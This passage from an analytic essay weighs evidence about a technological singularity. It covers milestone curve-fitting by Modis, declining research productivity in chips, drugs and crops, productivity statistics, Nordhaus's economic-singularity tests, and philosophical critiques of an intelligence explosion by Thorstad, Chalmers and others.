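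In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first released in 2022), Modis says that the exponential and the S-curve fit the old data about equally well except at the most recent point, which is the gap between these two milestones. In 2002 he had given the S-curve a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent, and he warned that these figures left out some sources of error.

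The newer study replaces most of the old lists. It keeps Sagan's and Boyer's, uses one by Modis and a colleague, and adds 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. Because ChatGPT was trained on a huge amount of existing text, its choices aren't independent evidence of which events people consider important. Several eminent scientists also suggested additions, but only after seeing Modis's list.

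Even researchers who accept the pattern disagree about what it predicts. Panov presented his results in November 2003, and his own method put the singularity in 2004, not 2027. Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity. He thinks milestones and population rose together as part of one process, and that both began to slow down around the early 1970s. He reads the fitted date as the change from acceleration to slowdown, though the milestone dates alone can't show that this change has happened.

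### Missing milestones and an early one

Modis published dates for his milestones. In his exponential fit, each gap between milestones is about 47 percent as long as the one before, so the gaps after the internet should be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Continued indefinitely, these gaps add up to only about 25 years, so the fit places infinitely many milestones before a fixed date. The fit is exponential in the number of the milestone but hyperbolic in calendar time.

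In 2002, Modis counted the predicted gaps between milestones from 2000, although the internet milestone is dated to 1995. His 2020 update, also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, counted from 1995, which moved the next milestone on the S-curve from 2038 to around 2033. He wrote that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential curve for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had occurred. His later paper added missing milestones for 2020 and 2021.

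He alone judged whether the milestones had occurred. With the original starting point, the exponential's dates are roughly 2013, 2020 and 2023, and a sympathetic reader could match these to CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines and ChatGPT. But the curve fails whichever events are chosen, because its entire infinite series of milestones should have ended by about 2020 on one count and 2025 on the other.

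Kurzweil makes the milder claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If one milestone arrived between 1949 and 1995, that doubling would have produced about eight more by now, but Modis counts one. Someone who included smartphones, social media, gene editing and several stages of AI could get much closer to eight, so the comparison is evidence against Kurzweil only if we accept Modis's standard for a milestone.

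The S-curve's predictions have been easier to reconcile with events. Modis suggested that the next milestone, which the curve placed in 2033, might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a mission to Mars. For the one after that, in 2078, he suggested teleportation or the creation of life. He then counted AI alone as the milestone, dated it to 2023 and refitted the curve. This moved the following milestone from 2078 to between 2050 and 2052, and he moved nanotechnology and bioengineering into that later cluster.

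Modis forecast a first gap of 38 years and recorded one of 28, an error of about a quarter. He could reasonably call that a fair result for such a rough method. But the milestone came early, which is evidence of faster change than his curve predicted. Modis still concluded that AI seemed to reinforce his view that complexity is at its peak. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) keeps the forecast for about 2050 but is more cautious about the method, calling it a heuristic and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue.

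He also forecasts the next milestone for 2050 using his main events and for 2052 using his full set of dates. The known scores will still be rising if it comes before 2051, with AI scoring higher than the internet, but will have started to fall if it comes later. He reads both forecasts as evidence that complexity is peaking now, even though they imply different trends.

A milestone in 2030 would be much harder to explain, because AI's score would then be 1/7, or 0.14, about four times the supposed maximum. Modis could still treat the new event as part of the AI cluster, as he did with social media, or fit a new curve with a later peak. Similarly, a believer in acceleration could count smaller events as milestones whenever a predicted one failed to appear. Particular curves can fail, as the exponential did, but both general theories are hard to refute while their supporters choose the events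 afterward.

Defenders of these timelines could make their predictions easier to disprove by naming the judges and the standard for a milestone before the predicted date. Researchers could also apply the method to lists published in 1900 or 1950. If the gaps between milestones in those lists shrink toward the year of publication, the acceleration comes mostly from the authors' point of view. If they shrink toward the 2020s, defenders would have much better evidence than they have now. One early attempt is hard to interpret. Korotayev notes that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams twice calculated when the acceleration of history would reach its limit, and got 1921 and 2025.

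## Research productivity and economic growth

Economists have long records of transistors, bushels of wheat and hours of work, which have natural units, unlike technological milestones. They also know roughly how much research went into improvements in these areas, so they can estimate how much effort each further step of progress takes, which a list of inventions cannot show.

### The cost of Moore's law

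Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, worked out how much research it took to keep the doubling going. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort in the chip industry by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the pay of college graduates. The result, the number of researchers the money could have hired, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year throughout, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. The amount of research that produced 35 percent annual growth in 1971 produced only about 2 percent in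 2014.

The factor of 18 is one of several estimates by Bloom and colleagues, which range from 8 to 26 depending on which spending they count as chip research. For Intel alone they get 347, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. They also assume that density grew at a constant rate. If growth has slowed, as recent transistor counts suggest, productivity has fallen further than they estimate.

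### Drugs and crops

Drug research shows an even steeper decline. Thorstad notes that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, helped name this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

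The decline has since stopped, at least by this measure. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts the break in the trend at around 2010. Approvals had ranged from 20 to 30 a year until then and have roughly doubled since. The FDA approved 56 new drugs in 2025, according to BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026). But many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients, and the recovery is small compared with the hundredfold fall before it.

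For crops, the size of the decline in research productivity depends on which research is included. Yields of the four main American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1960, roughly doubling by 2015. The table shows how research effort and productivity changed between 1969 and 2009, according to Bloom and colleagues. The narrow measure covers only work on better seeds, and the broad one adds work on pests, weeds and disease.

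| Crop | Effort (narrow) | Productivity (narrow) | Effort (broad) | Productivity (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

Cotton is an exception on the broad measure, but the other seven comparisons all show a fall.

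Bloom and colleagues used figures for the entire US economy to test whether new fields offset declining research productivity in older ones, and found that they have not. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

### When effort stops growing

The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish to go are the ones in shallow water that are easily fooled. Economists often write this as

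research productivity = δA^(−β),

where A is the level that technology has reached, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth forever. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while density rose by 35 percent a year, which makes β about 0.19. If the industry kept its research effort fixed from some year onward, the estimated growth rate of density after t years would be 0.35/(1 + 0.068t).

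| Years with fixed effort | Doubling time | Density if effort is fixed | Density if effort keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 years | 37 | 190 |
| 30 | 6 years | 306 | 36,000 |

Chips would still become about 300 times denser in thirty years, but their density would be less than a hundredth of what the old trend implied. Signs of the coming slowdown would appear in research budgets but not in a chart of transistor counts up to year 0, which would be a straight line on a logarithmic scale whether or not growth slowed afterward.

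Research effort on chips can't grow at 6.8 percent a year indefinitely if it has to come from people, because the population grows much more slowly and chip makers would eventually have to employ everyone. These figures suggest that computing grew exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers, whereas Kurzweil attributes the growth to advances in technology speeding up further advances.

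### Where more effort could come from

One reply is that companies did keep hiring, and a bet in 1990 that rising costs would soon end Moore's law would have lost. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short forum post, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. Since growth has sped up over the long run, this improvement must usually have outweighed the added difficulty. The argument agrees with Kremer's population theory and has the same weakness, which is that populations are no longer growing as they did.

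AI could replace the missing people. Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that machines able to do all production work would dramatically raise the growth rate, and that automating research would also speed up growth. The chip equation also implies that faster growth in effort would speed up progress, since density grows in the long run at the growth rate of effort divided by β. If effort grew by 13.6 percent a year instead of 6.8, density would eventually grow by 70 percent a year instead of 35.

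Falling research productivity makes the number of researchers, human or artificial, matter more, but it is not evidence against an AI-driven acceleration. Whether AI systems could multiply fast enough to offset the decline depends on the returns to research effort, r, which researchers have begun to estimate in AI.

In the drug industry, cheaper research tools have not been enough to raise productivity. Between 1950 and 2010, many of the industry's tools improved enormously, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than that of computing, yet the number of drugs developed per dollar fell a hundredfold. Scannell thinks the bottleneck is the laboratory and animal models that researchers use to predict whether a drug will work in people. Testing more compounds on a poor model of Alzheimer's disease does not improve the model. He expects AI to help with chemistry, which was already getting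 easier, but to improve the industry's overall productivity only modestly in the near term. An AI that could predict results in patients would remove the bottleneck, but he thinks the data for training one are bad and expensive to improve.

He also doubts that ideas for drugs have become harder to find. When a good drug's patent expires, it becomes cheap but works as well as before, and any new drug for the same disease has to compete with it. Companies therefore move on to diseases where research has always gone badly. They have also given up some very productive methods, such as the freer experiments done on patients in the 1950s, which would horrify people today. Some of the measured decline results from earlier success and better ethics.

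### Are ideas really harder to find?

*Should-Read*, an economist's blog post at Equitable Growth, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The question is a good one, because by 2014 a chip held roughly three million times as many transistors as in 1971. Even with an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. But Kurzweil predicts exponential growth, so constant percentage growth is the right benchmark for testing his theory.

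A more serious objection is that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the growth of crop yields or of the economy as a stand-in for the growth of ideas, which it never measures directly. If farmers are slow to buy a better seed, yields rise more slowly and research looks less productive than it was.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to Census records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. It finds the familiar pattern of research spending tripling with no rise in growth, but patents per research dollar went up. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.8 percent more. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth didn't weaken either. But the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own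 patents fell, especially after 2002.

Patent counts can rise because companies patent smaller advances, so the researchers also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. According to an essay in Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. The essay argues that ideas have become harder to sell, because the most productive firms now gain market share from weaker rivals less easily. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 Census Bureau paper on manufacturing, also finds that research now pays off better, but that its results go out of date sooner as competitors overtake them.

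This is strong evidence against the simple claim that researchers are running out of ideas. It is weaker evidence about unpatented ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and these may matter more for growth. Either way, a great increase in research has not made the economy grow faster. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the cause may be something governments can fix, such as weak competition, so critics shouldn't assume slow growth is inevitable.

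### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reached a gloomier result in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), which used citations to measure the originality of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. When a paper merely extends earlier work, later authors cite both.

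Their index for a paper is

D = (n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where n₁ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, n₂ is the number that cite both, and n₃ is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If ten later papers cite only the paper itself, five cite both and 25 cite only its references, D is 5/40, or 0.125.

The average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field of science between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents fell by about 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so their share shrank as the total grew. This resembles the finding about research productivity, in which more effort produced about the same output.

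The critique concerns papers for which the database lists no references. For such a paper, n₂ and n₃ are both zero, so any later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Vincent Holst and colleagues, showed that the data contained many of these papers and that a plotting error had hidden them from the published charts. Most of them do have references, which the database failed to record. Such gaps are more common for older papers, so the early averages were too high. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to these false scores and found that even randomly shuffled citations produced a similar decline.

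Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they exclude papers without references, even with their critics' own data and model. A smaller decline may well be real, but longer reference lists could also explain it. They give later authors more ways to cite a paper's predecessors, which increases n₂ and n₃ and lowers the index even if science is as original as ever. The originally reported drop of more than 90 percent is too unreliable to use as evidence that science is slowing, and the index does not measure progress directly.

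### When growth was fastest

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that American life changed fastest in the middle of the twentieth century. According to his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), output per hour of work grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. Electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed almost everything people did, and he points out that such changes can happen only once. Computers, in his view, mostly changed communication, entertainment and office work.

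Gordon's data for total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain, show the same thing. Nordhaus (2017) charts the data by decade in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell. It was about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014.

Gordon also considered the fast growth of 1996 to 2004 a temporary effect of the internet. He expected productivity growth to return, at best, to its rate between 1973 and 1996, about 1.5 percent a year for output per hour. He was right at first. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. Since then it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. That is faster than Gordon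 expected but slower than in the half century he considered best.

The newest figures look better still, though they are very noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate of productivity growth for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised it to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. It also raised the gain over the whole year to 2.4 percent, from the 2.1 percent in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

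Economists disagree about whether technology is responsible for recent productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University put growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent and told Fortune (2026) that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI starts to pay off. He added that confirming this would take several more periods of sustained growth. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, estimated 1.9 percent for the same year. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises without new technology when firms shed surplus workers after a disruption such as the pandemic.

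Even at Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 percent a year, output per hour would take about 26 years to double. A lasting rise from 1.5 percent to that rate would make people much richer and count against Gordon's view, but it would only return growth to about its mid-century rate.

### Computing and everything else

These averages hide enormous differences. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, used about 55 watts for each operation it could perform per second. Nordhaus estimated that the energy needed per operation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion by the time he wrote. Travel speed also increased greatly at first, but then levelled off.

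| Record | Performance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest crewed rocket plane (X-15) | 7,274 km/h | October 1967 |
| Fastest crewed jet (SR-71) | 3,530 km/h | July 1976 |
| Fastest airliner flight, New York to London (Concorde) | 2 hours 53 minutes | February 1996 |
| Fastest car (Thrust SSC) | 1,228 km/h | October 1997 |

The first official air speed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. From then until the X-15's flight in 1967, the record for crewed aircraft doubled about every eight years. If that trend had continued, aircraft would now reach about a million kilometers an hour. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and have not replaced it, so passengers now fly at about the speed of the first Boeing 707s in 1958.

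Physics was only part of the reason aircraft stopped getting faster. Supersonic aircraft burn a lot of fuel, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Aviation as a whole didn't stall, since flying has become much cheaper and safer since then. Engineers made improvements that passengers would pay for, which a chart of top speeds doesn't show.

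Medicine has progressed steadily without accelerating. Bloom and colleagues report that US life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 1.8 after 1950. The highest national life expectancy for women rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840. Manufacturing has done worse, with US output per hour growing by only 0.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.3 percent a year since.

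Sectors with slow productivity growth can hold back the whole economy even if computing keeps accelerating. As computing gets cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things like housing and health care. The economy's growth rate then depends increasingly on the slow sectors, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus looked for it in 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, but the effect slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

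### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus asked whether computing could come to dominate the economy. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when prices change. As information gets cheaper, its share of producers' costs rises if the elasticity is above 1, because they use so much more of it. If the elasticity is below 1, that share falls, and scarce labor and materials limit growth.

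An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its own growth rate. If information capital, such as computers and software, grew by 30 percent a year, it would add 1.5 percentage points to growth with a 5 percent share of costs and 24 points with an 80 percent share. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology improving by 10 percent a year, the economy looks fairly ordinary for decades, and then growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

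He derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data up to about 2015, in a draft of a paper he published in 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates some of them every month. The last column shows its ratings of 1 July 2026.

| What the test measures | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labor (elasticity above 1)? | Ambiguous, elasticity close to 1 | Not tracked |
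| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but about 100 years from a singularity | Strong evidence |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No, the ratio was falling slowly | Not tracked |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but more than 100 years away | One strong, two mild |
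| Is productivity surging in ways the statistics miss? | No sign of it outside computing | Not tracked |

For the last test, Nordhaus reasoned that if official figures understated the improvement in computers, the industries that use them would appear to have unexplained productivity gains. They didn't, at least not in all of them.

Stanford's economists dropped the fourth test because they think explosive growth could lower the ratio of capital to output instead of raising it, so Nordhaus's negative result on that test may mean little. They added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. Of their twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The interest rate indicator has moved from neutral to mild since an earlier version of the tracker. Overall, the lab finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

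The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, also reflect long upward trends that continued without suddenly speeding up. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that kept rising at its old pace can earn a strong rating.

Commenters on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, object that he relies on a few decades of data and a model with strong assumptions. His dates are the weakest part. He arrived at about 100 years by extending capital's share in a straight line, at 0.47 percentage points a year, until it reached 80 percent. By the bureau's latest count, labor receives a record low of 52.7 percent of business output, which leaves 47.3 percent for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate, that share would reach 80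 percent in about 2096, close to his date of 2100. But the share may not keep rising at a constant rate, and in his own simulation growth accelerates sharply after decades of little apparent change, so planners have no more reason to rely on his date than on Kurzweil's 2045.

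## Philosophical arguments against a sudden singularity

Nordhaus looked for a singularity in the American economy, but Good's intelligence explosion would begin wherever people build AI and might not show up in economic statistics until late. The case for expecting such an explosion still rests mostly on Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines, and Thorstad has written one of the most thorough critiques of that reasoning.

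He defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. His quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, and the discontinuity comes when they are so much more intelligent than humans that humanity's fate depends on them. Some advocates set the threshold at a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, sets it at a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

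AI that made science ten times faster, or that overtook people in every field and then stopped improving, would not meet this strict definition. Thorstad can therefore be right about the hypothesis even if AI changes the world a great deal.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to become credible. For example, evidence that is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise a 1 percent probability to only about 9 percent.

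A lot depends on the starting figure, which Thorstad doesn't give. One reason to set it low is that few things have grown at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, disagreed in a comment on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. He said that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that his paper is about intelligence and that he was happy to leave the economic singularity to economists, most of whom doubt it.

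Another commenter asked what evidence, short of a singularity itself, would convince Thorstad. He partly answers this in the paper, where he asks his opponents for a measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially.

A singularity may deserve attention even if it is unlikely. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers wrote that if there is even a 1 percent chance of one in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

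### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad's second reason is the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so artificial researchers would run out of easy discoveries just as people do. Even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

But research effort compounds too. Suppose that whenever an AI system's ability doubles, so does the amount of research it can do, and that the first doubling takes a year. The table shows how long later doublings take if each needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and if each needs 2.5 times as much.

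| Doubling | 1.5 times as much research | 2.5 times as much research |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 15 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 29 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 89 months |
| All ten | 3.8 years | 33 years |

Even as ideas get harder to find, progress can speed up or slow down. It speeds up if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Thorstad accepts this logic, and told Sevilla that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, only one of several reasons for doubt.

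The history of chips doesn't count as heavily against an intelligence explosion as Thorstad suggests. Between 1971 and 2014, chips became about three million times denser, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to even the square root of density, it would have grown about 1,700-fold, nearly a hundred times the 18-fold growth the industry needed to keep up its pace. The workforce didn't grow that much because chips can't do research, so companies had to hire people. If AI systems can do the research, Thorstad's best historical example is much weaker evidence.

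François Chollet, a French AI researcher, built a model in which self-improvement stalls. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he imagined a field with a finite stock of discoveries, where each researcher in turn picks the remaining discoveries with the most impact for the effort. In his simulations, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that impact falls exponentially, so an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its own work would still make less and less progress. This follows if each discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor, because their total impact is then finite. But his figures don't fall by a constant factor, which would have left the third researcher with 120 points. He also allowed that progress could be exponential at first if the stock of big discoveries was large, and he had no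 data on its size.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves applied the same idea to the brain. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that Kurzweil's timeline would require a massive acceleration in brain science. They expected progress to slow instead because of a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the structure of the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more about it. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the argument allows three routes to human-level software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but AI developers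 have mostly taken the third route, training large networks on text, images and code with very little help from brain science.

### The slowest step

Thorstad takes his bottleneck argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for an experiment. If AI does the thinking and programming instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can't run more than ten times faster however clever the AI becomes.

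More generally, if machines can speed up a share f of the work, measured by the time it takes, and make that share s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s).

| Speed-up of the faster steps | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Instant | 2 | 10 | 100 |

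Thorstad refers to nine-tenths of the component processes, but the figure in the formula should be nine-tenths of the time. If nine of a project's ten components together take only 9 percent of the time, completing them instantly makes the project about 10 percent faster.

The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up is enormous. AI research that would otherwise have taken until 2036 would be finished by the end of 2027. The thousandfold rise in intelligence that took twenty years in Thorstad's earlier example would take two years.

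He would say that this is still not a singularity. In his exchange with Sevilla, he distinguished accelerating growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, in which the rate jumps to a higher level and stays there. The distinction is sound, and a fixed bottleneck does rule out endless acceleration. But the distinction matters much less to anyone planning for the next ten years, who would have to cope with the jump either way.

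A tenfold speedup might not be quite enough to produce a singularity in the whole economy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, proposed calling it a singularity if the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26 percent a year. If everything that now raises output by 2 percent a year worked ten times as fast, growth would reach about 20 percent a year. That is roughly Nordhaus's threshold but short of Cotton-Barratt's, and reaching it would require factories, hospitals and governments to keep up.

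AI developers who run short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. These substitutes may not be good enough, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* treats data as a serious obstacle to self-improvement. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that for self-improvement to run away, models must keep producing better models, each gain must be larger than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it goes. The essay predicts that friction will break these conditions, so that in retrospect progress looks more linear than exponential. Even without an explosion, it predicts momentous and socially destabilizing changes within a few years.

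Kevin Kelly thinks experiments are the slowest step in science. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he mocks the belief that a clever enough machine could cure aging by reading everything and thinking about it. He argues that cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, answers that a machine could run experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and could choose better ones, perhaps learning from ten what people learn from a thousand. Protein research supports both sides. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most proteins in minutes, but only because it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Kelly's examples come from biology and physics, whereas most experiments in AI research run on computers, so his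 argument is stronger against instant cures than against fast progress in AI. He also grants that AI would speed up science.

In a 2017 essay, which MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes at length, Chollet argued that intelligence develops together with a body, a culture and a set of problems, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", he wrote. Civilization has been improving itself for thousands of years, and in his view its progress is roughly linear. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly separates a person's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools. Yudkowsky answered in the MIRI reply that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, yet people became much more capable than chimpanzees. His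 better example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. However, Go has fixed rules and an instant score, which most of science lacks. Chollet is right that a mind needs something to learn from, but the jungle is a poor comparison for AI systems, which already have access to most of what people have written and to many of their tools.

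Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster. By the formula above, thinking would have to take up about 98 percent of research time for that to be true.

### Physical limits

Heat, money and the laws of physics also limit growth. Thorstad again uses the example of the microchip. Packing in more transistors requires more power than a chip can safely take, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Any other way of improving AI will have its own limits, and growth will probably slow while engineers try to get around them, even if they succeed.

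Nobody seriously disputes that intelligence has limits. Yudkowsky objects that people treat "bounded" as if it meant "harmless". A supernova's temperature is finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it. The important question is how far away the limits are, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level intelligence for far less power than a data center uses.

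Thorstad's case is stronger if read as a claim about speed. Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, even once a machine has worked out exactly what to build. Physical limits are therefore another kind of bottleneck, and the argument from them has the same weakness, since a process with one slow step may still speed up a great deal.

### Intelligence and computing power

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

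If each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, an intelligence explosion would need enormous amounts of computing power. For example, if each doubling adds one point, going from 10 points to 20 would take about a thousand times as much computing power, and going from 20 to 40 would take a further millionfold increase.

But this argument has the same weakness as Felten's point about chess ratings, because the result depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers acknowledged that for any measure on which his own argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He tried to deal with this by allowing only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. But we can't tell by intuition whether a grandmaster is twice or a hundred times as good at chess as a club player.

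Thorstad invited anyone who disliked his examples to suggest a measure with consistent exponential gains, and added in 2024 that no plausible one had appeared. The research organization METR has since proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length has been growing exponentially. This is a good answer to the challenge as he stated it, but it does not show that intelligence itself grows exponentially, because a two-hour task may not be twice as hard as a one-hour task.

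Chalmers avoids this problem by making his argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. His argument needs some ability for which a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. The ability would also have to bring with it others that people care about, such as doing science. The question is then whether better AI systems bring the next improvement sooner, which can be measured without knowing how intelligent a machine is.

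### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a series of steps: people will build human-level AI, AI above that level will soon follow, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. The last step depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

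Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. Under the singularity thesis, it can design a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, machine intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the human level. Chalmers considered the possibility of such diminishing gains the most serious structural obstacle to his argument.

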